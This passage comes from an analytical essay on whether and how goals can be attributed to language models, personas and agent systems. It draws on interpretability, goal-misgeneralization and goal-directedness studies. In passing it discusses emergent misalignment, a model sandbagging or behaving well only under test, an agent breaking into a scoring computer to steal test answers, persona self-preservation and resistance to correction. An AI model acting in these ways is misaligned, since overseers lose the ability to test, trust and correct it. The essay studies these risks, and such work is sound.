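Some of these signals work somewhat like an intention. Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. A feature representing the word "rabbit" became active before the model wrote the second line, and it influenced the words leading up to "rabbit". If another model took over partway through the line, it would have to build its own stored signals from the text, and might end the line with "habit" instead.

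Anna's goal would be more than a sentence in the story if some internal state of the model formed before she set off, lasted while she walked round the chair, and influenced where she went. An experimenter could test this by changing only that state and leaving the text of the story the same. If Anna then went for a pear while her brother still wanted the apple, the state would represent her goal specifically, not just a general expectation about hungry people.

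Beckmann and Butlin tried a similar experiment on a character's identity. They began with a long conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as a conscious being. They left the text unchanged but shifted the stored signals from the model's earlier replies towards its usual assistant character. When they then asked "who are you?", the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times, and the edited model called itself a "language model" all ten times. On 12 further questions, the edit lowered the model's average score for speaking as a conscious being from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. Beckmann and Butlin describe the results as preliminary, and the experiment changed the character's stated identity, not its goal. Still, it shows that past internal states can help to sustain a character, because the character changed while the transcript stayed the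 same.

Beckmann and Butlin also cite evidence about preferences, from work by Gilg and colleagues on an internal signal that tracks how much a model favours a task. For the ordinary assistant, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When the model took on a malicious character, the signal became strong for phishing. The signal therefore seems to track the preferences of whichever character is active, which is a reason to attribute those preferences to the character and not to the model in general.

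Internal states can also influence a character across unrelated tasks. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in many other situations. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced this kind of change to features that represent misaligned characters. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the behaviour most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would show it.

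Anna may be a much shallower character than these. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps the internal activity of three models as they play 275 roles, including an editor and a jester. Beckmann and Butlin report that four dimensions account for 70 per cent of the variation between roles in one of the models. They suggest that models have a few stable characters, which they call personas, and that many other roles are superficial layers on top. An assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refuses harmful requests, but a model pushed more deeply into the role does not. In the first case, Voldemort's apparent goals have little effect when they conflict with the Assistant's.

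Even if we find a lasting internal state, we still have to decide whose state it is. Suppose a helpful assistant gradually becomes malicious during a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin consider three views of this case without choosing between them. On the first, a single mind has changed its character, as people say of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. On the second, a new mind has replaced the old one but inherits the stored signals from earlier in the conversation. On the third, the mind is the mechanisms that produce a persona wherever it appears, so the same mind could be present in many conversations.

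### A model inside a loop

Anna's apple is fictional, but a language model can also help fetch a real one. Suppose an engineer connects a model to a kitchen robot. A program keeps a file containing the instruction "bring the apple to the table", a description of the current camera image and a list of the steps taken so far. The program sends this file to the model, which outputs the next step. The robot carries out that step, the program adds the result to the file, and the process repeats until the apple is on the table.

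If someone asks the model only once, it suggests a route and stops. If the apple then rolls away, the model does nothing until someone asks again. The robot, its program and the model together do respond, because the new camera description leads the model to suggest a different step. This combined system can go round chairs, recover from failed attempts and follow the apple to the windowsill.

The engineer can also find out what each part contributes. Changing "apple" to "pear" in the file makes the robot go after a pear, but if the engineer replaces the model with another capable one, the robot still goes after the apple. In this example, the goal comes from the file, and the robot persists because the program keeps prompting the model for another step. The model supplies most of the skill, and could do the same for a second robot instructed to hide the apple.

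The AI researcher Nate Soares says a system wants something, in a behavioural sense, if it keeps turning back towards a target whatever obstacles it meets. A reader of his post objected that a language model would then want things as soon as it gave good advice about obstacles and somebody connected it to machinery that could act on it. The reader accepted this as a definition but said the model itself would still want nothing, even though it could be an adequate tool for long tasks. The reader thought that arguments about the danger of AI need a stronger kind of wanting.

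Another reader, arguing Soares's side, answered that it depends on where we draw the box around the system. The inputs and outputs of the model alone might show no worrying goal, even if those of the model and its surrounding program together did. As tasks get harder, developers also have a reason to let the combined system deal with more obstacles by itself. A dangerous system could therefore develop without anyone training a model that had goals about the outside world. This reader doubted that events would go this way, but even if they don't, the model can lack a goal that the robot system has, just as F lacks the simulated human's goal.

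Shanahan and colleagues accept that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" when the role has real effects. If a chatbot with access to email plays a swindler, its victim loses real money. Knowing what the combined system will do is enough to predict the theft, but preventing the next one also requires knowing whether the goal came from the instructions, the character or the model's training.

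Suppose the kitchen robot's file contains an instruction to steal the neighbour's apple, and the model has a stable Assistant character that refuses. Although the instruction and the program are the same as before, the robot stays where it is because the Assistant's preferences block the goal in the file. Editing the file would change what the robot is told to fetch but would not remove the Assistant's objection to stealing.

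"The AI wants the apple" is incomplete until we say whether "the AI" means the model, a character or the combined system. The same is true of "the AI wants to survive". Shanahan and colleagues point out that a character trying to preserve itself might protect the computers it runs on, the process that serves all its users, or only the current conversation.

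## What beyond observed behaviour is needed to attribute goals to AI systems?

Suppose we treat the kitchen robot, including its program and its language model, as a single system. Anyone who has watched it bring apples from cupboards and windowsills can predict that it will bring the next one too, and can plan lunch on that evidence alone, without knowing how the robot works.

### Long tasks and wanting

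Soares thinks that an AI system's behaviour and its wants are generally closely connected. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares replies to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything and thought this refuted earlier warnings about AI. Models at the time were also poor at long projects, such as large feats of engineering. Soares claims that the models' apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long projects are more or less the same fact, if "wanting" is meant in the behavioural sense of turning back towards a target whatever gets in the way.

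His reason is that long projects never go to plan. A system that switched to a new target after every setback would rarely finish one, so a system that reliably finishes them must keep returning to the same target. He makes no claim about what happens inside the system. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it got rid of the oranges inside it, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in, people would start talking about its goals, whatever its circuits were doing.

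There is a little evidence that long tasks depend on abilities of this kind. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports preliminary results from simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing problems in real software. However, better models tend to do better at most things, so the two scores might rise together even if fixing software doesn't especially depend on adaptability. The correlation also doesn't show that the models have any goals beyond the tasks in the tests.

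One commenter on Soares's post objected that a system can be good at answering the question "which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X. The same system would answer equally well if asked about Y. People can also think of ways to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it. Soares had used chess as an example of wanting in his sense, because a chess program reaches checkmate whatever moves its opponent makes. Another commenter pointed out that such a program makes excellent long-term plans but does nothing to stop an opponent who tips over the board. The program does pursue checkmate, but it responds only to obstacles that the rules of chess allow.

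Soares had already replied to a similar suggestion. He argued that a complete plan for, say, a series of biology experiments would be too big to write in advance, because it would need a branch for every possible result. Somebody has to keep going back to the system with new observations, and this repeated consultation amounts to pursuing the goal. His critics accept this but see no reason to stop asking. The person who writes the questions can change the goal at any time, whereas people who argue that AI is dangerous usually assume that humans can't control what it wants. The critics therefore think it is a mistake to conclude that a system would resist correction just because it "wants" something in the behavioural sense.

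They are right about that inference, but Soares partly fills the gap with a second claim, that a system may do well in training while pursuing something other than what its developers trained it to do. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and an observer of early humans might have thought they were trying to do this. The invention of birth control showed that people wanted other things, which had tended to produce descendants. If an AI system were like this, changing its instructions might not change its goal.

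Soares admits that he gives even less argument for this claim than for the first. A later review of his post adds that even if a system really wants to finish a long task, it might also want to act with integrity, and integrity could prevail when the two conflict.

### Where would an AI system's drives come from?

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Eric Drexler (2025) expects AI systems to have no drives of their own by default. He starts from the difference between evolution and training. Animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so self-preservation underlies everything else animals do. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve it at tasks such as predicting text and answering questions, but doesn't reward it for continuing to exist. Drexler compares this to breeding domestic animals, in which people select whatever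 is useful or pleasing to them.

He calls the result "responsive agency", meaning that a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role. He notes that a system trained to win a game has not been trained to want to play often, or at all. He replies similarly to the argument that almost any goal would lead an AI system to protect itself and acquire resources. That argument holds only if the system acts on a final goal, and a system can reason about goals without acting on them.

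Drexler claims less than his title suggests. He accepts that language models learn patterns of goal-directed behaviour from human writing, including self-preservation, and that the right prompt can bring them out. He also thinks that some kinds of training, or commercial pressure, could produce systems with lasting goals. But he argues that these goals would depend on particular conditions, which people could change, whereas an animal's drives are built into everything it does.

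*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, notes that Drexler says little about when people would want agents. This is a serious omission, because people often want them. The kitchen robot is useful because nobody has to tell it what to do when the apple rolls under the table.

*Computers Don't Want* (2025) raises a similar doubt about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares later wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The blog post accepts that a sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences.

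Soares and Drexler could agree that the kitchen robot, once asked for an apple, pursues it in the behavioural sense. They disagree about whether a more capable system would have aims that outlasted its instructions. Watching the system do what people ask can't settle this, because both of them expect it to do so. Drexler's evidence is the way people make AI systems, which gives reason to think that a drive for self-preservation is less likely in an AI system than in an animal. It can't rule out such a drive, since training can also produce traits that nobody selected for.

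### Several goals with the same past

Arguments about the dangers of AI usually predict what a system will do in a situation that has never occurred. Shah's comment on jbkjr's essay, that the intentional stance doesn't explain why it succeeds in new circumstances, was aimed at these arguments. People who expect AI to cause human extinction typically say that it will do something new after its release because it pursues the wrong goal. But all the stance's successful predictions so far were about situations that didn't involve human extinction.

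Shah suggests that anyone who defines agency by the intentional stance should conclude that the risk from AI was never really about agency. To predict new behaviour, they would need other information, such as details of how the system works, trends in measured behaviour, or the kinds of solution that training tends to produce.

Predicting the simulated human was easier because we already know what hungry people want. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that the intentional stance always relies on such prior knowledge. We have it for people and familiar machines, but a neural network with a trillion parameters is very different, and we are still trying to find out whether it has anything like human goals. One reader correctly replied that goals have to be fairly simple, which leaves fewer to consider, but two simple goals can still lead to very different behaviour in a new situation.

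Ngo gives the example of a system that is rewarded for solving maths problems and can do nothing during training except think about them. Its training behaviour is equally likely whether its goal is to "solve maths problems by any available means" or to "solve maths problems by thinking about them", so watching it solve more problems in training wouldn't favour either goal. If somebody then gave it access to money and computers, the first goal might lead it to acquire more of both, while the second would not.

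Ngo suspects that the narrower goal may be more natural, because people's goals usually come with unstated limits. Someone who wants to put a cup on a table, but learns that this requires world peace, will leave the cup where it is. But Ngo is unsure which of the two goals training would produce.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They trained a system to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the character often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully, so the system had not learned to go after the coin. The mistake became less common when the coin's position varied in even a small share of the training levels.

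This is the problem of the person who "usually steps right", and the researchers solved it the same way, by moving the object. A behavioural test was enough here because they had thought of the right change. But nobody can list every situation that an AI system will meet in the world, and some are too dangerous to stage, such as giving a system control of a power grid to see what it does.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard recommend simulations for this purpose, but acknowledge that the results are useful only if the simulation is close enough to real life. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe another difficulty in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. A system with unintended goals might behave well in a test, or deliberately fail it, because doing so helps it achieve those goals. If the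 system could recognise such tests, running more of them would not reveal this.

Soares also worries that a system's behaviour may change as it becomes more capable. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI system that mostly does what people want in training might not do what they want at all if it were smarter. He is right that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour from a smarter system, but it is still some evidence for it, particularly if the tests included situations in which a bad goal would have led to bad behaviour.

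### Not trying or not being able to

Failures are hard to interpret too. If the kitchen robot comes back without an apple, it may have been unable to find one, or it may not have looked very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

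GD = (A − R) / (B − R)

where A is the model's actual average result, R is the average result of acting at random, and B is the best average result that a system with the model's capabilities could achieve. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower out of two blocks. If random choices produce an average height of 15 centimetres, full use of the model's abilities would produce 17, and the model actually averages 16.5, its score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A model that measures blocks badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

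In the experiment, models chose actions in a text-based world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. They could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, that is 0.8 centimetres for one measurement and about 0.2 centimetres for the average of 16, so a model with the tower as its goal had a good reason to keep measuring.

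Everitt and colleagues measured each model's capabilities by giving it the parts of the task separately. For example, they asked it to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then calculated B by simulating 10,000 attempts at the tower in which the builder made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while random actions replaced their own or irrelevant passages from Wikipedia interrupted them.

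Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most failed to use their full abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, then output a statement that it should probably take more measurements, but took no more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

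The scores measured how well a model did relative to its abilities, not whether it succeeded. No model did perfectly when it had to plan two towers and build them despite the interruptions, but those two models scored very highly on that task because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers when told which ones to build, but no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable tendency.

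When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved modestly but still fell short of what its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made the towers worse.

A model with a low score may still have goals. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and either aim would conflict with taking 16 measurements of every block. Everitt and colleagues compare this to a person who weighs a task against saving energy. They measured only how strongly the models pursued the goal in the prompt, not any goals acquired in training.

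A high score is also ambiguous. The system that played CoinRun would have scored well for reaching the coin as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level. Everitt and colleagues' measure helps distinguish a system that lacks an ability from one that doesn't fully use it, but it can't show which of two goals a successful system is pursuing. All eight models are now out of date, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

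### Looking for goals inside a model

If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every test, researchers could look for a difference inside the model. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, made an early attempt. They began with policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. On their definition, a policy is more goal-directed if it is more likely to come from choosing a reward at random and looking for a near-optimal way to earn it than from choosing a policy at random:

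G = P(policy | someone optimised a random reward) / P(policy | someone chose it at random)

They also compared ordinary rewards with sparse ones, which the system can earn in only a few situations. A person rewarded only for eating the apple has to think further ahead than one rewarded for every step towards it. In small artificial environments with ten states and four actions, the policies that scored highly tended to keep more options open and spend less time in one place.

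Xu and Rivera then tried to extend this idea to the language model Llama 2 7B. They trained one copy on maths problems using feedback about a single random token in each text, and another using feedback about every token. A classifier learned to distinguish the two copies by their activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. It also worked on models trained with a different set of problems. It ranked models trained on one token per text as the most sparsely trained, followed by those trained on ten tokens and then those trained on every token.

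The experiment shows that the way a model is trained leaves a trace that a classifier can find, without showing that the trace is a goal. Feedback about one random token gives the model less to learn from, but it's hard to see why it would make the model look further ahead.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* includes two more general objections to looking for goals inside a system. One is that different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways, so there may be no internal pattern that always means "wants cheese". To illustrate, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then tested whether another classifier could identify each network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It did no better than chance.

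This is a good reason not to expect one goal detector to work on every AI system. But the classifiers were given only the networks' weights, not their activity while running, and a network that sorts points into two groups has no goal in the relevant sense. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the limitations of their classifiers might explain the result, although two different kinds both failed. The experiment provides little evidence about whether researchers can find goals by studying a single model closely.

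Their other objection is that a goal may depend partly on things outside the system. A mouse that has learned to search for cheese might represent it only as something yellow. Someone who read the mouse's brain perfectly would find "yellow" and still have to decide whether the mouse was looking for cheese. But they would then know to test the mouse by replacing the cheese with a yellow block. Similarly, if somebody had looked inside the CoinRun system and found that it kept track of the end of the level but not the coin, they would have known to move the coin. Looking inside a system can suggest behavioural tests that nobody would otherwise have thought of.

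Arghal and colleagues combined the two methods in a study of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which had to reach a goal square in a grid given as text. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from completely open to maze-like. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which rules out simple explanations such as "it usually goes right".

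A useless key did affect the model's behaviour. The model succeeded in every run that required it to fetch a key and unlock a door. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it may have learned from text about games that keys are worth having. If so, this is a weaker form of what happened in CoinRun, because the model still reached the goal in nearly every run without a door.

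The researchers then looked for a map of the grid in the model's activations. They gave a classifier the activations and the coordinates of a square, and it predicted what was in the square with about 70 per cent accuracy. Its best estimates of the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. So the model had at least a rough map, or enough information for the classifier to make one.

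They found that, on average, 57.9 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Some of these moves could fit the decoded map by chance, since at least one of the four possible moves is right on any map. Still, the result suggests that the model was often heading for the goal's location as represented inside the model. The simulated human does the same when it goes to the empty plate, and in both cases the mistake is evidence of a false belief, not of a missing goal.

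The activations also contained some information about the model's plans. A second classifier predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time using activations from just after the reasoning, and 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before it. With the earlier activations, however, it could predict slightly more of the route, getting the first five moves all correct in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

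Arghal and colleagues ran into difficulty when they tried to change the map by replacing some of the model's activations with those from a grid in which the goal or the model was in a different place. If the model was using the map, its choice of move should have changed. Replacing the activations in a single layer, at the places where the classifier had found the map, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the grid text or just before the model's answer. But replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is not very different from showing it another grid.

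Their classifiers therefore found information about the goal but did not show that the information in that place guided the model. Albantakis raised the same problem about the animats' brains. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes addressing it with interventions, to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store information about a goal and keep it stable.

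The kitchen robot stores its goal in a file, but nothing stabilises that goal. If we change "apple" to "pear" in the file, nothing changes it back. If the robot started looking for apples again a few minutes later, we would have to search for another copy of the goal, perhaps in the model, and for whatever had restored it. This return to apples would be a much better reason to worry about the robot resisting correction than any number of successful attempts to fetch an apple.

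### Two motives for the same conduct

Investigators may also have to work out a system's goal after something has gone wrong. Suppose that, during a test of its skills, an AI agent breaks into a computer it was not meant to touch. An attempt to steal the answers to the test would explain the break-in, but so would an attempt to find out how the scoring worked.

The investigators could choose between the two by looking at what the agent did once inside. An agent that wanted the answers would probably copy them, while one that wanted to understand the scoring might read the scoring program instead. The investigators could also read any reasoning the agent wrote down. Neither kind of evidence would be conclusive, because the agent may have opened the scoring program while looking for the answers, and the reasons an AI system writes down may not be what caused its actions.

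The agent's motive affects what the developers should do next. Moving the answers somewhere safer might be enough if the agent wanted the answers, but if it wanted to understand the scoring, it could have the same reason to break in wherever the answers were.

### Describing, predicting and assigning responsibility

Observed behaviour is enough to describe what a system does now, provided that the observer has varied the conditions and says which ones. "The robot brings an apple when someone asks for one, even if there is a chair in the way" is a claim about goal-directed behaviour that anyone can check. It would remain true even if a lookup table controlled the robot. The method of Everitt and colleagues can also measure how much of its ability the robot uses, again without knowledge of its internal structure.

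Predicting new behaviour may require more than observed behaviour, depending on how new the situation is. If somebody puts the apple on a different shelf, the robot's past behaviour is a good guide. If they give the robot a bank account and tell it to keep the house supplied with apples, several goals that fit its past behaviour equally well might lead to different actions. The best evidence would then be a test that distinguishes between those goals. When no safe test exists, we have to rely on what we know about the robot's training and on internal states that have been shown to affect its behaviour.

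We can often make a sensible decision about a system without identifying its goal. Suppose "keep the house supplied" and "acquire as many apples as possible" both fit everything a robot has done. We don't need to know which is right to see that the robot shouldn't have unlimited credit. The more harm a goal that fits the behaviour could do in a new situation, the stronger the evidence against that goal should be before anyone puts the system there.

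Assigning responsibility requires evidence about people as well as the robot. If the robot brings home the neighbour's apple, we can't tell who is to blame just from knowing that it was pursuing an apple. The owner may have told it to steal. Or the owner may have asked only for an apple, and the model took the nearest one because its developers had never trained it to respect other people's property. Or the model may have refused at first, and the engineer's program repeated the request until the model complied.

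The robot's movements could be the same in all three cases, so an investigator would need the file of instructions and a record of the model's replies. It would also help to rerun the errand with a different model, and to find out what the owner, the developers and the engineer knew beforehand. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* links the difference between apparent and stored goals to the question of who should be held responsible. Where a goal is stored can help show who put it there. But even if the robot had a goal of its own, the people around it might still be to blame, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for food the dog stole because it wanted it.
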